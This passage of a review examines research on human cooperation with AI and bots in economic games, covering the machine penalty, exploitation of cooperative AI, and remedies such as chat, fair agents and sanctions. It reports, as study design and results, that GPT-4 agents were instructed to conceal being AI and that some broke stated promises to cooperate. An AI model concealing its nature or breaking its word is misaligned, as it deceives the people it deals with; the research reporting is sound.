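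This result can be reconciled with the 2020 one, in which bots that introduced defectors to cooperators failed badly. Those bots only added ties, so defectors kept their defecting neighbours and cooperators gained defecting neighbours too. The learned planner also removed ties, which left defectors in small, cooperative neighbourhoods, where people are most likely to cooperate by the 2020 estimates. Its strategy may be a better solution to the same problem more than a discovery about forgiveness, since the program could see the whole network and change many ties at once.

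McKee and colleagues modelled their fixed rule on the 2020 method, but it only separated defectors from cooperators, whereas the cutting bots had also helped defectors leave each other. Their groups also had no bots handing out 10 cents a round, and played half as many rounds. Because of these differences, the fixed rule's 61.2% doesn't show that the 2020 method works less well than it first appeared to. The learned planner's 77.7% is close to the cutting bots' 79.4%, but nobody has compared the two directly.

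Newer research has mostly left people out. The planner in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), which divides up a shared resource on a network, has been used only with simulated players. *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026) reports that experiments combining changing networks with AI agents have mainly used agents that follow simple rules, not language models.

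### Who pays for exclusion

When a cooperator cuts a tie to a defector, the cooperator saves 5 cents a round and the defector loses 10. The group is 5 cents a round worse off until one of them changes behaviour or finds a better partner. With the cutting bots, defectors therefore bore most of the direct cost. The experiment also limited this loss, because everyone kept their tie to a bot, and a person whom every human had dropped would still have received 10 cents a round. Outside a laboratory, people who are dropped may have no such guaranteed partner.

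The bots based their offers only on the previous round, so they treated a committed free rider the same as a conditional cooperator who had defected once in response to others' defection. Such conditional cooperators are common, and may need only better neighbours. A rule that waited for two or three defections would spare more of them, but would also leave cooperators exposed to free riders for longer.

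The learned planner moved the cost onto cooperators. A cooperator in the core with ten neighbours, eight of them cooperating, would earn 30 cents a round, while a defector at the edge with four cooperating neighbours would earn 40. In the actual groups, defectors on average always earned at least as much as cooperators, although inequality was low overall. Defectors who switched to cooperating therefore gave up money, at least in the short run. McKee and colleagues suggest that they did so because they preferred fairness or wanted to conform. That would fit a cooperation norm, since someone whose neighbours all cooperate has good reason to expect them to continue. The gentler method relies on cooperators continuing to pay for neighbours who earn more than they do, and 15 rounds is too short to show how long they would put up with it.

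## Exploiting an AI partner that is expected to cooperate

In the 2020 network experiment, participants had to make the same choice towards all their neighbours, so they could not treat a bot worse than a person, as they can in a two-player game. Many experiments have found a machine penalty, a drop in cooperation when people believe their partner is a machine. People may distrust machines and expect them to defect, but as Yasseri and colleagues point out, they may also expect a machine to cooperate and feel less obliged to cooperate in return.

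In 2021, Karpus and colleagues ran nine experiments with 1,975 Americans to test whether people cooperate less with AI because they distrust it or because they are willing to exploit it. They thought distrust might well be the cause, because people often mistrust forecasting algorithms even after seeing the algorithms predict better than they do.

### How the trust game separates the two

In the trust game, the first player can stop, which gives each player 30 points, or let the second player choose between 70 points each and 100 for herself alone. If the first player thinks the AI will be selfish, he should stop. He can't exploit it, because if he expects a fair response, letting it choose is also best for him. The second player faces no risk, since her partner has already cooperated, but she can gain an extra 30 points (worth 60 cents) at her partner's expense by taking the 100. So if people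 distrust AI, more first players should stop when the partner is an AI, and if people exploit AI, more second players should take the 100 points.

The table gives the results for the 403 people who played this game and the 610 who played one of three games with simultaneous moves. Participants also said what they expected their partner to do.

| Game and role | Cooperated with human | Cooperated with AI | Expected human to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate |
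|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

People who moved first trusted the AI about as much as they trusted a human. People who moved second returned cooperation three quarters of the time when it came from a human but only a third of the time when it came from the AI, although they had expected both to cooperate. Confusion about the rules probably doesn't explain this difference, because the researchers excluded 2,713 people, nearly half of those who started, for failing a test on the payoffs.

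In games with simultaneous moves, people can also defect because they distrust their partner, so Karpus and colleagues looked separately at participants who expected their partner to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, 71% of these participants cooperated with a human and 54% with the AI. In Chicken, 73% cooperated with a human and 57% with the AI. Distrust explains the gap especially poorly in Chicken, where the best response to a defector is to cooperate, so people who distrusted the AI should have cooperated with it more.

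The evidence from the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken is weaker than the evidence from the trust game. The researchers used one-sided tests, which are reasonable if only a drop in cooperation would support the theory. Ordinary two-sided tests would give p-values for the overall differences of about 0.055 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.051 in Chicken, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. In the trust game, the difference between second players is large enough to be significant under either test.

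The researchers used the Stag Hunt to test whether people just wanted to beat the machine. In this game, a player who defects against a cooperative partner scores more than the partner but 50 points less than they would by cooperating. Few people did this, and cooperation was not significantly lower with the AI than with humans. Among those who expected their partner to cooperate, 98% cooperated with a human and 91% with the AI. The researchers attribute this small gap to participants being less sure of their prediction about the AI.

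Four further experiments repeated the trust game and Chicken with different descriptions of the AI. People still exploited it in the trust game. In Chicken, more people cooperated than before. The researchers attributed this partly to weaker exploitation and partly to people being more cautious and cooperative during the COVID-19 pandemic. The trust game result has held up better than the Chicken result.

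### When the partner has nothing to gain

The second player in the trust game could tell herself that she owes the first player nothing, because he may have handed over the decision only to try to get 70 points instead of 30. Karpus and colleagues designed a new game, Reciprocity, to remove this excuse.

The first player can stop or continue. If he continues, the second player can stop or continue. If she continues too, the first player chooses between $1 each and $2 for himself with nothing for her. The second player can't earn more by continuing than by stopping, so continuing is pure kindness. Continuing makes sense for the first player only if he thinks she will be kind, so that choice also shows what he expected.

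Of the first players, 86% continued with a human partner and 91% with the AI. When the partner was kind, 21 of 49 people (43%) returned a human's kindness and 11 of 51 (22%) returned the AI's. Those who took the whole $2 felt significantly less guilty if they had taken it from the AI. But most people also exploited the kind human, and the comparison included only 100 people.

### Japan and the United States

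In their 2025 study, Karpus and colleagues repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan, using translated instructions and similar payments. They compared the results with those of the 604 Americans who had played the same games in the earlier study. They had predicted that people in Japan would exploit the AI too, though possibly less.

| Cooperation rate | US, with human | US, with AI | Japan, with human | Japan, with AI |
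|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

It is safer to say that exploitation of AI was weaker in Japan than to say it was absent, as Karpus and colleagues do. Japanese second players cooperated ten points less with the AI, and the study was too small to tell whether this was chance. The researchers calculated that they had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap of the size they observed across the two games. The difference between the countries is clear in the trust game (p = 0.006). In the prisoner's dilemma, it is in the same direction but is not significant among people who expected cooperation (p = 0.33).

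The two samples were also collected at different times, the Japanese one in the summer of 2021, during the pandemic. The timing probably doesn't explain the result, since Americans still exploited the AI when Karpus and colleagues repeated the trust game during the pandemic. The Japanese participants were about ten years older than the American participants overall, but controlling for age and gender did not remove the difference in the trust game.

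The difference would matter to an AI that tries to maximise its earnings. At the American rate, an AI that moves first and hands over the decision earns about 24 points on average (34% of 70), less than the 30 it would get by stopping. At the Japanese rate of 56%, it earns about 39. An AI that learned from experience would therefore stop handing the decision to American partners but keep handing it to Japanese ones. Karpus and colleagues warned in 2021 that machines that learn to expect less cooperation from people may become less cooperative too.

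After the game, participants rated their guilt from 0 to 6. Americans who had exploited a partner averaged 1.5 if it was a human and 0.7 if it was the AI. Japanese participants who had exploited the AI averaged 2.5, and they felt about as guilty about exploiting a human. They still rated their happiness at 5.1, compared with 5.7 for the Americans.

### Experiments that found no overall gap

Some experiments have found that people cooperate about equally with humans and machines. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025), 402 people in the United Kingdom played one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with partners labelled as human or AI, and as male, female, non-binary or of no gender. They cooperated with humans 50.7% of the time and with AI 47.8% of the time, a difference that was not significant.

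But the reasons for defecting did differ. When people defected against a human, they had expected cooperation in 29.9% of cases. Against an AI, the figure was 41.1%. The effect on the overall rates is easier to see as a share of all choices:

| Choice | With human | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defected, expecting cooperation | 15% | 21% |
| Defected, expecting defection | 35% | 31% |

People exploited the AI more but distrusted it less, and these differences partly cancelled out. Recording only people's choices would not have revealed either difference.

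The main tests make the results look more certain than they are, because they treat every choice as independent even though each participant made several. People also may not report their expectations honestly. Someone who has defected against a human might say that she expected him to defect, because that sounds better, but might not make this excuse when the partner is an AI. The trust game avoids this problem, because the second player knows that her partner has cooperated.

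The gender label mattered more than whether the partner was human. People cooperated with partners labelled female 58.6% of the time and with those labelled male 39.7% of the time. They were also most willing to exploit the AI labelled female. The researchers suggest that the gender labels may have made the AI seem more human and so narrowed the overall gap between cooperation with humans and with AI, but they did not test an AI without a gender label. The remaining gap came mostly from men, who cooperated 47.9% of the time with humans and 42.7% with AI, compared with 52.9% and 51.9% for women.

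In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) ran a laboratory experiment in Spain with an artificial agent that played on behalf of a human. People were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a human in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, but less likely to cooperate with the agent when they played a fixed number of rounds with the same partner. Participants' stated beliefs suggest exploitation, since those who expected their partner to cooperate were more likely to defect if that partner was the agent.

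The gap appeared only in the repeated game, which is odd because a player who defects there can lose the partner's later cooperation. People may have thought the agent would be slower than a human to retaliate. In Harrell and Traeger's ten-round games, participants also cooperated much less when they thought they were playing a bot. But people don't always cooperate less with an AI in repeated games. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people who could chat with their partner in every round cooperated about 8 percentage points more with an AI than with a human. The most common strategy towards the AI was to cooperate unconditionally, which 40% of people did, compared with 15% towards a human.

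Most people do not exploit a partner they expect to cooperate. Mutzner and colleagues added a prisoner's dilemma after their public goods game, and nearly half of the participants expected their partner to cooperate and cooperated themselves, whether the partner was labelled human or AI. Exploitation, where a participant expected cooperation but defected, was one of the less common patterns.

### Why people exploit machines more readily

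The simplest explanation for why people exploit machines is that doing so has no victim. Brain-imaging studies fit this idea. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* describes one in which a brain region associated with working out what others think was active when people played rock-paper-scissors against a human, but not against a machine that followed a known rule.

The lack of a victim cannot be the whole explanation, though, because a third of the second players in the trust game gave up 60 cents for the AI's sake. People also hold machines responsible for unfair treatment. *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) reports that, in experiments with more than 6,000 participants, people gave up their own money to punish unfair machines as often as unfair humans. None of the exploitation experiments varied whether participants believed the AI could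 suffer, so none directly tests whether the lack of a victim explains the exploitation.

A closely related explanation is that people feel no guilt about exploiting an AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt*, a study of shopping, proposes that people see their dealings with AI as a plain exchange, in which a lack of kindness breaks no norm. The evidence from games comes from the two studies by Karpus and colleagues, where only people who had exploited a partner could report guilt about it. Far fewer Americans exploited a human than exploited the AI, and those few were probably less prone to guilt than average. They still felt guiltier than the people who had exploited the AI, which makes the evidence more convincing than it first looks.

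The comparison between countries is harder to interpret. Japanese participants reported more guilt about exploiting the AI than Americans did about exploiting humans (2.5 against 1.5), but in the trust game they exploited the AI more often than Americans exploited humans (44% against 25%). This is the opposite of what we would expect if the amount of guilt determined behaviour. The two groups may use the guilt scale differently, and what matters may be whether people feel worse about exploiting a human than a machine. The researchers measured guilt after the choice and did not manipulate it, so they can't say whether it changes behaviour. They also suggest other possible reasons for the Japanese results, including greater concern about reputation and a stronger tendency to imagine a person who benefits from the AI's success.

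In 2021, Karpus and colleagues also suggested that people don't see a machine's cooperation as a compromise. On this view, a person who cooperates has weighed her own interests against the shared ones and given something up, while a machine has done what its programming or training led it to do, so there is no sacrifice to return. In the Reciprocity game, people exploited the AI even when it had nothing to gain by cooperating, but they may still have thought it gave up nothing by being kind. People also exploited the AI in the trust game when they weren't told that it was being developed to care about outcomes much as people do. None of these studies tested the idea directly by comparing an AI that people believe could have defected with one they know must cooperate.

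The explanation with the best direct test is that no human profits from the machine's earnings. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, the American participants chose between a selfish and a more generous division of money, sometimes after their partner had moved first. How often they chose the more generous division depended on who received the partner's earnings.

| Partner and who received its earnings | Share of generous choices |
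|---|---|
| A human, who kept them | 29.9% |
| A machine; an uninvolved person | 24.3% |
| A machine; its programmer | 23.5% |
| A machine; participants not told | 14.5% |
| A machine; the machine itself | 13.4% |
| A machine; nobody | 9.4% |

Telling people that a human would receive the machine's earnings closed about 60% of the gap between how they treated a human partner and how they treated a machine whose earnings were left unexplained. The researchers also estimated that people who were ahead would pay 53 pence to give a human partner an extra £1, about 31 pence to give it to a machine with a human recipient, and almost nothing to give it to the other machines.

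Some of the gap remained even when a person received the money. Similarly, people exploited an agent acting for someone else in the repeated games of Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues, and participants in one of the later trust game experiments from 2021 exploited the AI although they knew its earnings would go to an institution. However, an institution attracts less sympathy than a person, and the 2021 study did not test an AI that earned money for a particular individual.

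Most experiments don't tell participants who gets the machine's money. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* found this in 132 of the 160 studies whose instructions it examined, and it was also true of most of the 2021 experiments. When people aren't told, they seem to believe what suits them. Among participants who had divided money with a machine without being told where its share went, 41.9% thought that nobody received it, compared with 18.2% of people who only read the same instructions and so had no selfish choice to justify.

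## Fair play, conversation and sanctions as remedies

The surest way to avoid the machine penalty is to make people think the machine is human. Researchers have also looked for honest ways to get people to cooperate with a partner they know is a machine as they do with a human.

### Messages helped and disclosure hurt

*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms for repeated games and found that S++ did best overall. S++ chooses among a set of simple strategies, some of which reward cooperation and punish defection. It also keeps an estimate of what it can earn, called its aspiration level, and considers only strategies that might reach that level. If its earnings fall short, the level drops. S++ cooperated well with copies of itself, but in four games with people, the two sides cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds.

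Crandall and colleagues then let the program exchange messages from a fixed list, such as proposals and threats. In their last study, 66 people played three repeated games, including Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and the program. The program usually did what it had proposed and kept cooperating once both sides had started, while many people did neither. But players couldn't see who their partner was, so this study doesn't show whether messages would be as effective coming from a known machine.

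Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, directly measured how much cooperation falls when people are told their partner is a bot. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either a human or S++, this time without messages. About half of the participants were told truthfully which kind of partner they had, and the rest were told the opposite.

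People cooperated in 46% of rounds with the bot and 41% with humans. Believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points, which more than cancelled the bot's advantage. For most of the game, people cooperated less with a disclosed bot than with a known human. The gap closed towards the end only because cooperation between humans had declined.

Labelling the partner as a human or a bot made no significant difference to cooperation in the first round. In the second round, the odds of cooperating were about 1.6 times as high for people who thought their partner was human, whatever the partner had just done. People seem to have been as willing to start cooperating with a bot as with a human, but less willing to continue.

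Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also told 190 people that they would probably do better by treating the bot as a human, but this made almost no difference. The advice may well have been good, since people who cooperated more with bots also tended to earn more. Disclosure also affected the bot's behaviour. Its aspiration level fell further when people knew it was a bot, which made it less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. Karpus and colleagues warned about this kind of feedback in 2021.

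### An agent that puts itself slightly first

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) make the boldest claim to have removed the machine penalty without hiding that the agents were AI. Their paper, *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly*, reports an experiment with 1,152 students in China. The journal version, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026), covers the same experiment but more carefully describes its findings as correlations.

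Each student played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner every time. Each player earned 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 80 and the other earned 10. Before choosing, each player sent two messages in their own words. Students knew whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines" in half of the treatments, and knew only that partners could be either in the rest.

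The agents ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, and differed only in a short description of their character:

- The cooperative agent cared about its partner's payoff and feelings, and aimed to help and not compete.
- The selfish agent cared only about its own payoff.
- The fair agent wanted to maximise its own payoff but also cared about fairness and about its partner, though it put itself first.

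No agent had instructions on whether to cooperate or keep its word. The table shows how much less often, in percentage points, students cooperated with each agent than with a human.

| Agent | Students knew it was a machine | Students were not told |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 3.8 (not significant) | 2.2 (not significant) |
| Cooperative | 16.9 | 6.3 (not significant) |
| Selfish | 26.5 | 12.5 |

When students knew they were dealing with a machine, they cooperated with the fair agent about as often as with a human. They cooperated much less with the agent that almost always cooperated, even though it was the better partner.

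All three agents were good at getting people to agree. Even the selfish agent declared an intention to cooperate in its messages at least 99% of the time. Students and fair agents agreed to cooperate in 87.5% of rounds, compared with about 80% in the other treatments. But the effect sizes that Wang and colleagues report imply that while the cooperative agents kept virtually all of these agreements, the fair agents broke about 10% and the selfish agents about 70%.

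The fair agents rarely broke agreements to take advantage of someone. Experts in game theory read the reasoning the agents wrote before each choice and found that when the fair agents defected, it was mostly to avoid being cheated or ending up with an unequal result. In simulations without messages, the fair agent cooperated 96% of the time with a program that always cooperated and 41% of the time with one that always defected.

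### Why the more generous agent did worse

Financial incentives cannot explain why students treated the fair agent better, because a purely selfish student had slightly more reason to defect against it than against the cooperative agent. Defecting earns 10 points more than cooperating if the partner cooperates, and 30 more if the partner defects. The average gain from defecting is therefore 12 points against a partner that breaks one agreement in ten, compared with 10 against one that always cooperates. The players also chose simultaneously and never met again, so a student who defected did not have to fear retaliation from that partner.

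Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanation is strong reciprocity, which means being willing to cooperate at some cost to oneself but ready to stop if others don't do the same. Many people behave this way, and so did the fair agent, so people may have seen it more as someone to whom the usual rules of give and take apply.

Students' ratings of their partners, on a scale from −3 to 3, give this idea some support.

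| Partner | Trustworthy | Intelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Human | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fair agent | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Cooperative agent | 2.4 | −0.1 |
| Selfish agent | −1.4 | 0.6 |

Students trusted the cooperative agent most and still often defected against it, which fits the earlier evidence that people exploit machines they expect to cooperate. They also thought it was less intelligent than the others. Among students paired with agents, those who rated their partners as more intelligent cooperated more, and trustworthiness mattered less. But seeming intelligent is not enough to get people to cooperate, because students thought the selfish agent was as intelligent as a human and cooperated with it least.

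Wang and colleagues also report that human cooperation was highest when agents broke a few of their promises. Based on its coefficients, their fitted curve peaks when agents break about 18% of promises. This is weak evidence that breaking promises helps, because the curve combines all three kinds of agent. Its rising part may partly reflect other differences between the cooperative agent and the fair one, such as what they wrote in their messages. Making the cooperative agent break promises at random might make it less reliable without increasing human cooperation.

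Part of the penalty also remained, because students broke their agreements with the fair agent significantly more often than those with humans. Overall cooperation rates were similar partly because the fair agent had reached more agreements.

### Different cities and a wide margin

The experiment's most serious problem is that its treatments ran in different cities. Among the students who knew what their partners were, those who played with humans, cooperative agents or selfish agents were in Kunming, while those who played with fair agents were in Xi'an. If students in Xi'an are generally more cooperative, the fair agent would look better than it is.

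The treatments without disclosure help to check this, because the human and fair-agent treatments both took place in Xi'an. Cooperation differed between them by only 2.2 points, although students could usually tell whether their partners were machines. Without disclosure, cooperation was only 4.1 points higher with the fair agent than with the cooperative agent, which was tested in Taiyuan, and the difference was not significant. The evidence that a fair agent does about as well as a human is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does better than a cooperative agent.

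The 3.8-point gap is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly −5 to 13 points, so the fair agent may still have faced a moderate penalty.

The agents had instructions to sound human and not to reveal that they were AI, even when the students already knew. The paper therefore doesn't show how people would respond to an agent that openly talks like an AI. It also covers only games with messages, so a fair agent that can't talk might do worse.

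### One conversation with an AI

*Playing Against the Machine*, which compared chats with an AI and with a human, also tested how much conversation is needed. Its 234 participants, at two British universities, played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with an 80% chance of continuing after every round. The AI was a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and those who played with it knew it was a chatbot.

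| Partner | Chat | Participants | Participants' cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | None | 54 | 49% |
| AI | Before the first round | 72 | 84% |
| AI | Before every round | 54 | 85% |
| Human | Before every round | 54 | 76% |

The study has four main findings:

1. Conversation greatly increased cooperation with the AI, and one exchange at the start was enough. In an earlier experiment with human pairs, by Dvorak and Fehrler, chatting before every round had added another 11 points.
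2. With chat, people cooperated no less with the AI than with a human. The 8-point difference in the AI's favour was of borderline significance (p = 0.051) and shrank to 3 points in the last three games.
3. People used different strategies. Tit-for-tat fitted 40% of those who played with a human but none of those who chatted with the AI before every round, who most often cooperated unconditionally.
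4. People talked differently to the AI, and what players said usually predicted what they did. Players kept 94–98% of their conditional promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish.

The third finding is less certain than it looks, because a person who always cooperates and a person who plays tit-for-tat make the same choices until someone defects. When people chatted with the AI before every round, only 16% of rounds came after a defection, which left little data for telling the two strategies apart.

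The fourth finding needs a bigger correction, because the figures for promises and threats combine statements by people and by the AI. In the games with chat before every round, the paper's percentages imply that people made only about 14 of roughly 560 statements containing a threat, and the AI made almost all the rest. The difference between promises and threats therefore mostly reflects how GPT-5.2 behaved and is weak evidence of whether people keep their word to a machine.

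The analysis of how people talked covered only the messages humans wrote. People discussed payoffs in 14% of their exchanges with the AI and 5.5% of those with a human. They were also more likely with the AI to discuss whether their partner would keep its word. They may just have been following the AI's lead, since it wrote long messages about strategy.

Location is a confound here too, because the two groups that chatted with the AI were in Lancaster, while the group that played the AI without chat and the group that played with humans were in Birmingham. A difference between student populations is unlikely to explain a 35-point effect of chat, but it could easily explain an 8-point difference between partners. People also had more time for each chat with the AI (up to two minutes) than for each chat with a human (40 seconds).

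The study also had no human pairs without chat, so it can't show that conversation removed a machine penalty. There may have been no penalty to begin with. The study does support the conclusion that people who can talk to an AI cooperate with it at a high rate.

### Why one exchange was enough

In this game, a selfish person has good reason to cooperate with a partner who retaliates. Two players who cooperate earn 30 points each per round, and two who defect earn 17 each. Someone who defects against a cooperator earns 37, a gain of 7 points. If the partner then defects for the rest of the game, the person earns at least 13 fewer points in every later round than if both had kept cooperating. The game has an 80% chance of continuing after each round, so four more rounds follow on average, and the expected loss is at least 52 points.

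GPT-5.2 nearly always began by cooperating and rarely defected first. Without chat, it almost always punished a defection, for 2.4 rounds on average. Cooperating was therefore usually the profitable choice, but people who couldn't talk to the AI had to discover this for themselves. About 40% of them played as if they had decided to always defect. The share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three, which suggests that some people were learning. They could have learned much the same thing from a short conversation at the start.

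The researchers also think the AI's predictability explains why further chats added so little. Two humans may need to talk again after one of them defects, but there is less to repair with an AI that does what it said it would do. When cooperation did break down, the human had usually defected first.

This differs from the bot in the study by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, which also rewarded cooperation and punished prolonged defection but could not explain its behavior. Its partners had 50 rounds to learn how it played, yet the effect of the label persisted. Fair play by a machine may not increase people's cooperation much if they can't easily see how it plays.

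### Rewards and punishments together

Sanctions can also give people a reason to cooperate. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, tested sanctions in a public goods game with nearly 2,000 Americans in groups of four. Everyone in these groups was human, but the researchers told some participants that their three partners were machines.

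The groups played 20 rounds. Each member received 20 units per round, and the experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.6. In some conditions, members could then pay 4 units to give another member 12, or pay 4 units to take 12 away. These incentives are strong because contributing all 20 units leaves a person 12 units worse off than keeping them. A single reward therefore makes up for that loss, and a single punishment takes away everything a person gains by contributing nothing.

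The table shows how much less people contributed when they thought that their partners were machines.

| What members could do after each round | Gap in units, 95% interval |
|---|---|
| See only the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See what each member gave | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See this and reward | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See this and punish | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See this and either reward or punish | −1.5 to 2.3 |

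Rewards and punishments each increased contributions about equally whether partners were labelled as humans or machines, so the gap remained. It disappeared only when members could use both rewards and punishments. Among people who thought they were playing with machines, having both raised contributions by 1.8 units compared with having only one (p = 0.025). Among people who thought they were playing with humans, having both lowered contributions by 1 unit, which was not statistically significant. If both estimates are right, about a third of the reduction in the gap came from people contributing less when they thought they were playing with humans.

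The remedy closed the gap in contributions but not the gap in rewards. When both tools were available, members used 46% of their opportunities to reward partners they believed were human, but only 31% with supposed machines. Each reward creates a net gain of 8 units for the group, so with three partners who could each reward them, members of the "machine" groups missed out on about 3.6 units each per round.

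Makovi and colleagues looked for an explanation in how people reacted to rewards. When only rewards were available, people who had received two or three from supposed humans kept their contributions steady, while those who had received them from supposed machines gave less in the next round, as if testing whether a smaller contribution would earn the same rewards. This drop disappeared when punishment was also possible. The possibility of punishment seems to have mattered more than its use, because members used only 2–4% of their opportunities to punish.

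The researchers call this explanation exploratory. They had not predicted that the combination would work, and they came up with the explanation after looking at the data. The statistical test that supports it (p = 0.022) uses the same data, so it can't independently confirm it. Different conditions also ran on different days, and no one has yet shown that the result holds with other costs for rewarding and punishing.

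Because all the partners were people, the study shows how a machine label affects a group whose members reward and punish as humans do. Real software might reward and punish more consistently, or people might resent it more. How much the label reduces giving may also depend on how many partners carry it. In an extra comparison without individual feedback, participants who thought only one or two of their three partners were machines gave as much as those who thought everyone was human.

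### Norms, incentives and beliefs

In the successful treatments, people had some reason to think that their partners wouldn't always tolerate selfish behavior. The fair agent sometimes defected, GPT-5.2 could say in advance that it would retaliate, and group members could take money from a free rider. A partner that simply gives, like Wang and colleagues' cooperative agent, offers no such reason. People who have this reason may adopt a norm of cooperating with machines, or they may just work out that defecting would earn them less.

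The results with sanctions look more like people avoiding a loss than following a new norm. People gave less to supposed machines when it seemed safe, and stopped giving less when doing so could lose them money. If a norm had formed, contributions should have stayed up after the sanctions were removed, but the experiment had no phase that tested this. Makovi and colleagues' main evidence also covers only what people gave, not what they thought others expected of them.

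Conversation in the repeated games may have affected cooperation by changing people's beliefs about what the AI would do next. A selfish person who has learned that the AI will retaliate should cooperate, so a norm isn't needed to explain the results, though it could still have played a part. People who chatted with the AI before every round often seemed willing to overlook its defections, which is hard to explain by fear of retaliation. Measuring people's beliefs about the AI before they choose would help distinguish these explanations, and the researchers suggest this as a next step.

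The experiment with the fair agent is the most likely case of a norm forming, because the financial incentives were slightly against cooperation. After the game, students guessed how often other participants had cooperated and earned a bonus if they were right. Students who had played with fair agents gave the highest estimates, higher even than the estimates of students who had played with humans. Wang and colleagues conclude that the fair agents established cooperation as a social norm.

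The measure covers only what students thought others did, which is half of what Bicchieri means by a norm. The comparison with human pairs is also uneven. Students who had played with humans had just seen ten other participants choose, while those who had played with agents had seen only agents and had to guess what other people did. They may have based their guesses on the agents' behaviour or on their own.

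Among students who thought that other participants cooperated 40–60% of the time, those paired with humans cooperated significantly more than those paired with any of the three agents, including the fair one. Expecting others to cooperate seems to put less pressure on people to do the same when the partner is a machine.

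## One generous, matching or selfish bot in a group of four

When their only partner is a machine, people often treat it worse than they would treat a person. Mutzner and colleagues tested whether this still happens when the machine is one member of a group of four. Their 236 online participants played ten rounds of the public goods game in fixed groups of three people and one bot. Giving everything instead of nothing cost a player about 4 pence each round.

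The researchers told some groups that the fourth player was an AI and others that it was a human. They also gave the bot one of three rules. The generous bot always gave 100 tokens, the selfish bot always gave nothing, and the matching bot gave whatever the group had given on average in the previous round. Nobody told the players which rule the bot followed. After each round, players saw the group's total and their own earnings, but not what each member had given.

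Every group contained a bot, including those labelled as all human. The experiment can therefore measure the effect of the label and compare the three bots, but not measure the effect of replacing a person with a bot.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered their predictions. They expected people to give less, and to follow each other's example less, when the fourth player was labelled AI. They also expected the generous bot to raise contributions and the selfish bot to lower them. The results supported none of these predictions.

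### Testing for the absence of a difference

In all six conditions, average contributions started at roughly 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40. People gave an estimated 0.40 tokens less when the bot was labelled AI, with a 90% interval from 3.75 tokens less to 2.95 tokens more.

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, explain how an equivalence test can distinguish a negligible difference from one that the experiment was too small to detect. Researchers first choose the smallest difference that matters to them, in this case 5 tokens. They then run two tests, one to see whether the data rule out a drop of at least that size and one to see whether they rule out a rise of at least that size. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, any real difference is probably smaller than 5 tokens.

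A shortcut is to check whether the whole 90% interval lies between −5 and 5. This works because a 90% interval leaves out 5% at each end, one end for each test. The interval from −3.75 to 2.95 lies within those limits, so it passes.

The method assumes that researchers choose the limit before they see the data, but Mutzner and colleagues did not preregister this test. In the January 2026 version of their paper, they reported a very similar interval and wrote that they could not claim formal equivalence. They added the test against 5 tokens, about an eighth of what people typically gave, later. Any limit above 3.75 tokens would have given the same result, so the exact choice of 5 matters little. Readers can still apply their own limit to the interval, which does not rule out a difference of 3 tokens.

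### The later dilemma and the questions about norms

The partner in the later prisoner's dilemma was presented as another member of the group, but was simulated and always cooperated. People who had given more in the group were more likely to cooperate, and this relationship looked almost the same under both labels. The label itself made no significant difference, but with 114 people in one condition, 122 in the other and about half of them cooperating, a gap would have to be around 13 percentage points to be significant. Because the partner was supposedly from the same group, the game doesn't test spillover to new partners.

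Participants rated the social appropriateness of contributions on a scale from 1 to 4. Giving nothing scored 1.3, giving 25 tokens 2.4 and giving 50 tokens 3.2. Giving 75 tokens and giving all 100 scored almost the same, at about 3.45. The ratings did not differ significantly between labels.

People's beliefs about each other were also accurate. The median participant thought the others had given 40.8 tokens, and the actual median was 41.0. The median answer to how much one should give was 45.6. Under both labels, people thought one should give four or five tokens more than the group actually gave.

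These answers suggest that the label did not change the norm for people. They are weaker evidence about the norm for bots, because the questions were about contributions in general. Participants might think that 50 tokens is respectable for a person but that a machine, which has no use for money, should give all 100.

People in groups with a labelled AI answered only one of the survey's eight general questions differently. They agreed slightly less that they had aligned their behaviour with what the group expected of them (p = 0.031). Eight independent tests would produce at least one result below p = 0.05 by chance about a third of the time. But this question comes closest to what Bicchieri calls a normative expectation, so it would be worth asking again in a larger study.

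Most participants in the AI condition also thought the AI had contributed to the group's success. But it gave nothing in about a third of their groups, so they probably couldn't tell whether it was contributing.

### How a group total dilutes one bot

A bot that gave everything had surprisingly similar effects to one that gave nothing, partly because of arithmetic.

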